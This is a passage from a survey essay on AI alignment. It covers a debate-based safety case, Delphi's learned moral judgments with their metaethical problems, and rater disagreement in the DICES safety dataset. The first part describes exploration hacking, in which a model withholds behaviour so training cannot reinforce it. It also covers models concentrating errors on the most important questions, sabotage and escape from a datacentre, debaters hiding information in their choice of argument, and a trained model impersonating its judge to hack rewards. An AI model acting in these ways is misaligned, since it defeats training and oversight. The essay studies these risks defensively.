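| Debaters at their best play give few wrong answers. | False arguments do not win merely because nobody can find the flaw, and judges make few systematic errors. |
| The error rate stays low in use. | Developers keep judging and retraining the system often enough. |
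| A few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. | The setting is low-stakes. |

The first assumption is necessary because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries. If a debater knows a decisive objection but never raises it, training cannot reward the objection. Rewards then level off, just as they would if the model had nothing left to learn. When a model deliberately avoids trying a behaviour so that training won't reinforce it, researchers call this *exploration hacking*.

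One possible test keeps one debater fixed and trains its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, there were probably few strong objections left to find. But one model plays both sides in this sketch, so the opponent could be holding back too. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap in their argument.

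The third claim addresses changes in the inputs, which PAC guarantees do not cover. Developers keep using debates to score the agent's actions while it is in use, and regularly retrain it on the results.

### What a low error rate guarantees

A learning-theory guarantee carries over more directly here than in the earlier cases. If the first three claims hold, at most a fraction ε of the system's outputs is wrong, averaged over the questions it receives. This bound has the same form as a PAC guarantee, and in a low-stakes setting it may be all developers need. They do not have to show that the system has good motives, or even define what bad motives would be.

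Suppose ε is one in a thousand and the system produces a million outputs. About a thousand of them will be bad. If each wastes an hour of a researcher's time, the company loses a thousand hours. But the guarantee is useless if a single bad output is enough for the system to escape from the datacentre.

To make "low-stakes" precise, let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. *Regret* is the total loss over T decisions compared with an aligned system. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on regret that, up to a constant factor, is

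ρk√T + ρεT

The first term comes from adapting to new inputs, and the second comes from errors that training does not remove. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and ε is 0.001, the terms are 100,000 and 1,000 for a million decisions, and 1,000,000 and 100,000 for 100 million. Per decision, the first term falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the second stays at 0.001. Retraining more often reduces the first term, but reducing the second requires a lower error rate.

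### Where the errors fall

To defend the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions sabotage would require and argue that the agent cannot take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions and the error rate is 0.001, so a run contains two bad actions on average. Suppose also that producing a convincing false paper requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, only about one run in 20,000 contains ten or more.

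But a capable model might behave perfectly in four runs and take ten bad actions in the fifth. The average error rate would still be 0.001, but one run in five would end in sabotage.

PAC theory bounds how often a fixed classifier errs on randomly drawn inputs, but it does not restrict which inputs the classifier gets wrong. A model that can recognise the most important 0.1% of questions could answer only those wrongly and still satisfy the bound. A research agenda from UK AISI describes this as the worst case for safety, in which an advanced model strategically controls its failures.

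Buhl and colleagues allow for some of this by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible. They also rely on resetting the datacentre to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs, though they warn that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. A version of the model trained to check papers also debates each paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently misses a flaw 10% of the time, all five debates in a set of five will miss it once in 100,000 times, but a flaw that exploits a weakness in the judges could pass all five.

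In a *high-stakes* setting, where one or a few errors can be catastrophic, retraining may come too late, and the third and fourth claims fail. Developers could instead generate many candidate actions and judge them before the system carries one out. Buhl and colleagues expect this to help only partly. They still think the low-stakes case is worth defending, because early systems might do essential alignment research in low-stakes settings.

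### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The second claim fails if a dishonest debater can win with an *obfuscated argument*, one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

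Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. An honest opponent who has to pick the false claim will succeed one time in ten, and must then choose again among ten smaller ranges. After six rounds, the chance of having chosen correctly every time is one in a million. Obfuscated arguments also arose, unplanned, in earlier experiments on debate.

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, does not require the opponent to find the flaw:

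1. The *prover* answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover earns a reward if the next round shows an error in the direction it named. The larger the error, the larger the reward.
5. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimates.

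In the example, the estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover can't find the false claim either, so it can't earn a large reward.

The main theorem covers honest and dishonest provers. It depends on an argument's stability, which is how much small errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion. An argument has stability parameter s if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s × e.

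Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning ten of the 40 leaves a tie. If we choose those ten at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being overturned, but the majority always disappears, so s is 4. If a proof has 40 essential steps and we put an error in one at random, each step has only a 2.5% chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails, so s is at least 40 (lower is better).

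If the prover can answer every subquestion correctly and the argument is stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/s^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth of the argument. This holds whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly) / s^(d+1) + a small margin

A prover that lies on 20% of the questions can therefore earn little more than 80% of the reward guaranteed to an honest prover. The second part does not require stability. Unstable arguments may lose when they are true, which makes the system less useful, but a prover still cannot gain from false ones on average.

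Brown-Cohen and colleagues then show that the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as possible to the prover. The result also assumes that the prover can answer every subquestion, and that its arguments are stable, on all but a share ε/s^(d+1) of questions. These conditions allow far fewer failures than the conclusion does. For example, if at most 0.5% of answers may be wrong, ε is 0.001. If s and d are both 4, s^(d+1) is 1,024, so each condition can fail on only about one question in a million.

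The estimator may need more computation than the prover, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one using the true answers, so real training would have to find an estimator some other way.

Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on this protocol before the proof was public. An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's present authors found and fixed the error. Even the corrected theorem concerns average rewards and does not guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict in any particular debate.

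### Mistakes that judges share

The theorem assumes that human judgment is the ground truth in the last round. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but *systematic errors*, which judges make in the same direction, remain no matter how many labels the judges give.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can cause such errors. They used AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some debates, one side used anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. These techniques shifted the verdicts of 369 participants towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had selected manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary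 debates might show a smaller effect. The study was too small to establish which techniques worked.

Suppose rhetoric lowers the share of people who choose the right answer from 55% to 46%. The majority vote of 1,001 independent judges would then go from being almost always right to being wrong more than 99% of the time.

Debate can still improve on people's initial judgment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas talking to one model that argued for a single answer did not help. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. With AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop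 that could be due to chance. These mixed results matter for the safety case because it relies on simulated judges.

UK AISI hopes to design debates that account for systematic human errors without knowing where they are. One idea is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Another is to assume that people are wrong about some unknown share of questions, and to check whether errors in the worst possible places could reverse the conclusion. If an answer rests on 1,000 human verdicts and up to 1% may be wrong, the system would report uncertainty whenever changing up to ten of them could reverse the answer. This second approach still requires someone to decide what share to assume.

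Some risk would remain even with good judges. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments and use that choice to convey other information without affecting the verdict.

### What happens when models train on debate

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the first clear evidence that debate training can reduce reward hacking, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that she won, and Bob's was the remaining share.

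When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy first rose and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 60% of the way through training she was doing so in almost every solution. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% when the reward came from true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first figure and the last. Keeping accuracy near its peak may matter more than raising the peak, since developers without true answers would not know when to stop training.

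These benefits depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Allowing Alice a rebuttal made up for much of the damage.

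The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. This result is relevant to the first claim of the safety case, but the test is mild because a model that deliberately avoided exploration might be harder to correct.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the narrower requirement that a critic help a weak judge label a stronger model's answers. They did no training. On code and logic puzzles, the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. These differences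 plausibly explain when a critic helps, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Both studies used tasks with answers that a computer can check, but the safety case depends on debate working on research questions whose correct answers nobody knows.

### A criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, criticises alignment safety cases in general. It argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power without adopting the practices that make safety cases useful there. Developers tend to assemble the argument when a system is ready for deployment, and to call the system safe because tests have not found a problem. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions throughout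 its development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards first, then reduce the risks at every stage from design to decommissioning. Developers should also record which risks remain and who has accepted them.

The complaint about deployment applies less to the debate sketch than to many others, because its first two claims concern training and its third requires training to continue. Feakins and colleagues themselves include debate training as possible evidence in their example of a better safety case. But the sketch lists three ways the agent could do harm (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the datacentre) and analyses only the first. It also depends on staff resetting the datacentre and retraining the agent on schedule, which no theorem about debate can guarantee. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the company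 commit to regular external checks that it follows these procedures.

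## Delphi: moral verdicts with no agreed ground truth

The debate safety case leaves out questions that depend on value judgments. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Delphi, a language model, for those questions. They trained it to predict moral judgments about everyday situations and put it online in October 2021. It output "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

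Formally, Delphi does ordinary label prediction. It takes a description of a situation and outputs a verdict, and crowdworkers supplied its training labels. But people disagree about what would make a moral label correct, and about whether anything could.

### The data and the outputs

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) calls Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, a "moral textbook" of 1.7 million judgments, built from existing datasets. Many of the situations came from an advice column or a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers turned these into rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am.

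The collection contains far fewer than 1.7 million independent judgments. The same action could appear alone or as a question, each with or without background. The researchers also reversed rules automatically, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" with the label "disagree". Sample-size formulas in learning theory apply to independent examples, so each of these variants adds less than a new independent judgment would.

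Delphi is an 11-billion-parameter model built on one already trained to answer common-sense questions. Given a situation, it labels the action good, bad or discretionary (up to the person) and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". Given a moral statement, it outputs agreement or disagreement, also with a short phrase.

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training examples (about 1,400) and 93.2% with all of them, according to the journal version of the paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*). This fits the idea from weak-to-strong research that labels mainly draw out what a model learned in pretraining.

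### What 92.8% measures

The 2021 and 2025 versions of the Delphi paper both report a headline accuracy of 92.8% on new examples. The 2021 version says Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" that often, while the 2025 version says its predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers". The later wording is more modest because it doesn't imply that the crowdworkers were right.

Even "match" overstates what the figure measures. It is the average of two scores, 91.2% for situations and 94.3% for statements. The researchers showed each of Delphi's phrases to three crowdworkers and passed it if at least two found it plausible. Several phrases can be plausible for the same situation, so a phrase can pass without matching the original label. Direct comparison with the labels gives a wider range of results.

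| What the model has to predict | Delphi | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Bad or not bad | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 98.0% | 50.0% |

Combining "good" and "discretionary" raises the score for situations by 13 points. Jiang and colleagues justify combining them with examples like eating apples, which is good in a sense but not much of a moral achievement. However, the combined category hides the difference between a duty and an option. If people think a driver ought to stop and help after an accident, and the model labels stopping "discretionary", the two-way score counts the label as correct.

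The test situations were also easier to judge than moral questions in general. One of the source datasets deliberately left out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The annotators were mostly educated, white Americans. So the 92.8% is good evidence that similar annotators would accept Delphi's verdict on a similar everyday situation. For comparison, GPT-3 scored 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% with none.

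### When the labels are not the standard

Some of Delphi's outputs were absurd. It labelled practising drums okay at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm. It labelled torturing a cat okay "if others don't see it" and genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay and spending $15 billion wasteful. Such cases are rare in ordinary test data and barely affect average accuracy, but the public went looking for them, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

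To look for social bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement by Delphi as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Adding the word "should" lowered the overall rate to 0.2%. Without "should", a statement can be read as a claim about how the world is, and poor people do not have this right everywhere.

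This test uses a different standard from the accuracy test. If crowdworkers are prejudiced, a model that reproduces their prejudice predicts their labels correctly. Jiang and colleagues could call the result a bias only because they assumed that everyone has these rights, whatever the crowdworkers thought.

To correct the model, the researchers trained it on another 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from subjects where it had done badly, which lowered the two error rates to 0.7% and 0.1%. They also built a second system that combined Delphi with rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill". It breaks a situation into parts, collects verdicts on them from Delphi and the rules, discards conflicting verdicts, and takes a majority of the rest. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm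 Bank. Crowdworkers supplied the labels for both tests, so the rules made the system better at predicting one set of crowdworkers' labels and worse at predicting another.

### Is a predicted verdict only a description?

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole task and consider any model of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy".

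They argue that a model can generalise only if its training situations represent those it will meet, and that nobody knows what a representative sample of morally relevant situations would look like. The labels also mix different kinds of judgment. Delphi output "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both "if you're Mormon" and "if you're pregnant", although the first is a religious rule and the second is health advice. It labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, though this is bad for the drinker's health rather than morally wrong. Even if the model learned its data perfectly, it would only mimic the judgments of one population at one time.

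Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is to averaging moral judgments. When a crowd once guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close, which was possible because the ox had a true weight. They think it is a category error to treat morality the same way. Majorities in parts of Europe hold hostile views of Roma people, and a model trained on their judgments could reproduce those views. Earlier majorities accepted slavery, and societies changed their minds through argument and dissent. A trained model takes no part in that process, and nobody is clearly answerable for its verdicts. Talat and colleagues also deny that such a model can be purely descriptive, because calling an act wrong is a claim about how people ought to behave.

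Jiang and colleagues reply that predicting a moral belief does not mean endorsing it. The World Values Survey has published people's moral views since 1981, and its results are not recommendations. Jiang and colleagues also reject the use of Delphi as a moral authority. They defend averaging judgments without taking a side on whether moral truths exist. If such truths exist, many judgments together may come close to them, as many guesses do to the number of marbles in a jar. If not, people still construct a morality from such judgments. Conflicts between labels do not matter either, because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, although Delphi does not do this itself.

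A survey reports what share of a particular population disapproves of an action. Delphi outputs only "it's wrong", without indicating who thinks so or how many disagree, which weakens the comparison with a survey. *Position* (2026) describes newer benchmarks that test whether a model captures the spread of moral opinion, which is closer to what a survey reports.

The marble comparison works only if people's errors mostly cancel out, and shared prejudices do not. Talat and colleagues say that moral questions, unlike the question of the ox's weight, have no single verifiable answer. But they also hold that discrimination against Roma people is unethical even where most people favour it, and they therefore need to explain what the majority gets wrong.

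### What a moral label could be

Metaethics studies what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them correct. If a crowdworker labels "lying to protect my loved one's feelings" as okay, the main metaethical theories give different accounts of that label.

*Moral realists* think some moral claims are true whether or not anyone agrees with them. On this view, a label is fallible evidence of the moral facts, much as a radiologist's reading of an X-ray is fallible evidence of disease. A radiologist can check a reading with a biopsy, but a crowdworker has no comparable test for a moral judgment. Predicting actual labels is useful to the extent that people are good at detecting moral facts. Labels from calmer and better-informed people would be stronger evidence, but they could still be wrong.

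On an *ideal-observer* theory, a moral answer is right because someone judging under ideal conditions would give it. Roderick Firth's 1952 version describes an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them, is impartial and dispassionate, judges consistently, and is otherwise normal. If that observer would approve of the lie, the lie is right, and there is no further fact the observer could miss. The target is therefore the label this observer would give, and the crowdworker's label is a guess at it, probably made in a few seconds.

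*Constructivists* hold that the right answer is whatever a suitable procedure produces. John Rawls, whose work inspired Delphi, asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. In 1951 he had proposed that philosophers collect many people's moral judgments and look for the principles behind them. By 1971 he also wanted the principles to correct the judgments, with each adjusted to the other until they agree, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. Labels are inputs to this procedure, which may overturn them, so predicting labels is not the same as carrying it out. Predicting idealised labels makes sense only if they are the verdicts people would give after completing the procedure.

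*Expressivists* think a moral statement expresses an attitude rather than reporting a fact. A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and adds disapproval. On this view, predicting actual labels is a reasonable project in psychology, since it is a fact that the crowdworker tolerates the lie, but the label is evidence only of that attitude. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn still allow for moral error, because people can disapprove of their own present attitudes and admire a better-informed outlook. Someone who does so has a reason to want idealised labels, but that reason comes from their own commitment rather than from a moral fact they have discovered.

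None of these theories guarantees that the actual label is the right answer. A cruder theory, on which "wrong" just means "most people here disapprove", would make Delphi's training target exactly right, but it would also mean that the first opponents of slavery were mistaken until they won over a majority.

### Ideal judgments that nobody has observed

Learning theory starts from a sample of inputs with their labels. If the target is the ideal verdict, no such sample exists, because developers have only verdicts from tired, hurried and partly informed people.

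The forum's filter had a similar problem with the moderator who overlooked spelled-out telephone numbers, but anyone could check that moderator's labels against the written rule. A model that predicts actual moral labels perfectly might differ from the ideal verdicts in about 10% of cases or about 40%, and nothing in the labels would show which. In the weak-to-strong experiments, researchers could measure the supervisor's error because they had the true answers. No one has a list of the ideal moral verdicts, so developers cannot calculate the performance gap recovered.

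Developers could try to approach the ideal in steps. If 60% of people call an act permissible after a minute's thought, 50% after an hour and 45% after a day, the share might then level off at 44%, keep falling, or rise again after a year. Extrapolating requires an assumption about how judgments change beyond the conditions anyone has tried, and no available label can test that assumption. The Alignment Research Center raised a similar objection to asking a model for the judgment of a perfect evaluator.

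Someone must also decide which conditions are ideal, and that is partly a moral question. More reflection is not always an improvement. Admiration for filial piety once grew so extreme in China that people praised someone as a model for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. People who compete to show their virtue may think a great deal about morality and end up further from what an impartial observer would approve of.

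Consistency is easier to test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gives AI agents dilemmas in which two courses of action are defensible. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a developing chemical leak and must either act or wait for a human. The agent loses no points for either choice. Its score depends on whether its choices are consistent and coherent, and on whether they are correct when the right answer is clear. A test like this can show that Delphi's verdicts on drumming are inconsistent without anyone deciding when drumming becomes rude. But it cannot show that a system's values are good, because a system can be consistently cruel.

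### The question changes the label

Developers who settle for actual labels still have to choose what to ask annotators. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters if the question is about facts or about a rule. They used photographs of clothes, meals and dogs, as well as online comments, and wrote a rule for each category, such as an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs.

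One group of annotators did not know the rule and only reported features, such as whether the dog looked aggressive. The researchers then inferred from these reports whether each item broke the rule. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether each item broke it. The feature reports implied more violations than the direct judgments did, although the two methods should agree when a rule simply bans a feature. The average difference between the two sets of labels ranged from 8% for the dress code to 20% for the dogs. Models trained on the feature labels also predicted violations where people applying the rule found none.

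The researchers did not establish why. People may be more lenient when they know they are judging someone's conduct. Whatever the cause, a PAC guarantee covers only the question the annotators answered, so collecting more feature labels would not close the gap.

Delphi's training data contain the same kind of substitution. One source dataset records whether annotators found social media posts offensive. Jiang and colleagues rephrased each post as an action, such as "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women", and changed the label "offensive" to "bad", which turned the annotators' description of the post into a moral verdict on posting it.

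The label also depends on how the actor is described. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) compared moral judgments of a repairman and a robot in the same situation and found no significant difference. Judgments shifted substantially when the robot's action was described as the product of human design. People relied much more on rules, and less on outcomes, when they judged the programmed robot or the engineers who programmed it. Chen and Xie suggest that drawing attention to the people behind a machine makes moral constraints seem stronger.

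This is awkward for developers because every robot is a product of human design. If annotators judge "the robot" without being reminded of this, their labels may permit actions that they would forbid with the reminder. Labels about what a person should do raise the same problem, even though people judged the repairman and the robot alike. Developers have no obvious way to choose between the labels. The reminder might cause an irrational reaction, or it might draw attention to something that matters, such as the difference between making a desperate choice and deciding in advance how a machine will treat strangers. A realist would ask which judgment is closer to the truth, but developers cannot determine that from the labels.

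Talat and colleagues point out that many of Delphi's situations do not specify who is acting. They also cite an experiment in which people chose differently in a moral dilemma depending on whether they read about it or experienced it in virtual reality. A company that used such labels to guide a robot would assume that neither the actor nor the setting matters.

### Reaching agreement without a correct answer

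People make acceptable decisions every day without first settling what is ultimately valuable, so one response to the lack of ground truth is to model how they do it. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms offer such a model in their book *The Pursuit of Happiness*.

Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Bob says it would give him 3.5 units of happiness, and Alice says it would give her 1. His units may be smaller than hers, and there is no common scale for comparing them, so this does not show that Bob should have the cookie. If they still agree that Alice should have it, Narens and Skyrms regard their agreement as a *convention*, meaning that it could just as well have gone the other way.

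To predict the convention, they start with how each person compares what is at stake. For Alice this is the ratio

(Alice's best outcome − Alice's worst outcome) / (Bob's best outcome − Bob's worst outcome)

with every outcome valued on Alice's scale, including her estimate of what it means to Bob. Bob works out the same ratio on his own scale. The two will usually differ, and the model describes how they could come to agree.

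Suppose Alice's ratio is 1.6 and Bob's is 0.4, so each thinks they have more at stake than the other. In every round of discussion, Alice gives up 20% of the remaining difference and Bob gives up 10%. They eventually agree on 0.8, which is below 1, so Bob gets the cookie. If the percentages are reversed, they agree on 1.2 and Alice gets it.

A label that records such a decision is evidence of where two people settled. Because that is observable, label prediction can work, especially if the data include each person's starting position and how readily they give way. But the outcome may reflect one person's stubbornness or fear of the other. Developers who train on conventions have to trust the process that produced them, because they can't tell from the outcomes alone whether it was fair.

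Other approaches also treat labels as provisional. Richard Pettigrew considers people whose values change over time, and proposes giving weight to what their past, present and future selves value, so a label from today is only one of several inputs. Abram Demski wants people to be able to correct a system's answers, how it interprets their feedback, and feedback at every further level. The system would therefore also have to learn the rule for learning from labels.

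### Whether developers can leave metaethics open

Jiang and colleagues believed they could sidestep the dispute over moral truth, but Dai argues in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* that AI alignment cannot avoid it. He compares the problem to cryptography, where amateurs are often confident in weak codes, and experts can prove them wrong by breaking the codes. Philosophical theories can rarely be refuted as clearly, so people can remain confident in theories that contradict one another. He advises people to keep developing metaethical ideas but not to build highly consequential systems that depend on them.

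In the discussion of *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, he gives two examples of how relying on the wrong metaethics could go badly. First, if moral realism is true, an AI should look for moral truths rather than be aligned with human values, but building it to follow objective moral truths would be disastrous if realism is false. Second, if moral statements only express attitudes, he thinks it follows that people cannot be wrong about their values, so developers need not help them reflect. Withholding that help would be disastrous if people can be wrong. Expressivists like Blackburn would dispute the inference in the second example but agree that an AI should not treat every present attitude as final.

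Training on labels can build in one of these positions without anyone choosing it. Suppose a model predicts that most people now consider it fine to eat octopus, but would change their minds if they learned more about how octopuses feel pain. If developers train an assistant on people's current verdicts, it will act as if current opinion determines whether eating octopus is wrong. If they train it on the verdicts the model predicts people would reach after learning more, they assume that better-informed judgments have more authority. If they want the assistant to find out whether eating octopus is wrong, neither set of labels is the target.

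Dai suggests designing systems that do not depend on a controversial theory, and explaining why the outcome would be acceptable under each plausible theory. Delphi meets this standard as a research tool, since realists and expressivists can agree on what American crowdworkers would probably say. An assistant that acts on the predictions is much harder to defend in this way.

It may still be possible for a limited set of verdicts. Killing or enslaving people is wrong by almost any standard in use, and developers can train a system to recognise and refuse such actions without first settling what "wrong" means. Moral theories also agree on most everyday situations, which make up most of Delphi's data. They disagree on questions such as how to treat digital minds or how many people there should be in the future. Few crowdworkers have thought carefully about these questions, so labels collected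 today would mostly record first reactions.

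## Safety ratings on which raters disagree

Delphi's single verdicts don't show how much people disagree. To study such disagreement, Google researchers asked many people to judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting collection, Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety.

### How much the raters disagree

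In each conversation, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer within five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last response. The main set has 350 conversations, and 123 people in the United States rated all of them. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, or 36,400 in total. Each rater answered 16 questions on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

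A trust and safety expert also labelled the 350 conversations, and a panel of five experts verified the labels. The majority of raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations. On 30%, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority's was "safe", and on 4% it was the other way round. A model that predicted the majority label perfectly would therefore match the expert label on 66% of the conversations.

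*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the response unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

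The majority label for this conversation depends on who the raters are. In a pool of only Black and White raters who judged in these proportions, "unsafe" would be the majority label only if fewer than 59% of the raters were White.

The majority label also depends on which raters happen to be chosen, because most annotation projects use only three to five per item. If 60% of a population would call a response unsafe, there is a 32% chance that most of five randomly chosen raters would not. With 101 raters, the chance is about 2%.

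### Do groups of raters really differ?

With 350 conversations and many possible groups, some large gaps will appear by chance. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore compare how well the members of a group agree with each other and how well they agree with everyone else:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

A value above 1 means the group shares a view that sets it apart. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times, leaving the ratings unchanged, and checked how often the shuffled groups produced a value as extreme as the real one.

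Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Latine raters had a value of 1.14. White men had the highest value, 1.26, largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had the lowest, 0.54, so they agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other. There were only nine White men and nine Asian women. After a correction for the number of tests, only the value for White men remained significant.

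Even in the most cohesive group, Latine women, agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure can look low when there are many raters, but the result suggests that a rater's demographic group is a poor guide to their ratings. Homan and colleagues analysed both DICES sets together and found that demographic traits mattered mainly in combination, such as race with gender, and that the severity of the harm also mattered.

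### Error, ambiguity and conflicting values

Developers can reduce disagreement by training or replacing raters who make mistakes and by rewriting unclear instructions. Neither remedy will produce agreement among raters who understand the task but disagree about what is acceptable.

Some carelessness is visible in how raters work. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also looked closely at raters who disagreed with others unusually often. That test could exclude people with sincere minority views, so they inspected each suspicious rater's answers before removing anyone.

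In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (May 2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues inferred each rater's implicit rules from the labels. Their models label a conversation "safe" unless it contains certain combinations of features, such as a false claim together with a change of subject by the chatbot. The researchers then compared each rater's rules with rules inferred from the expert labels.

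They found all three causes in DICES:

- *Error.* Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response.
- *Ambiguity.* Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions did not settle whether such responses were safe.
- *Values.* Millennial raters objected when the chatbot responded warmly to a user who believed the Earth was flat and then steered the conversation to Mount Everest. Older raters were more likely to accept this.

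As a check, the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference from their labels. But the method recovers only the rule a rater follows, and someone still has to decide why the rater follows it. A rater who condemns the whole conversation may have misread the instructions or may think a chatbot should never take part in one like it. Developers could clarify the instructions and ask again, and only the raters who had misread them should change their answers.

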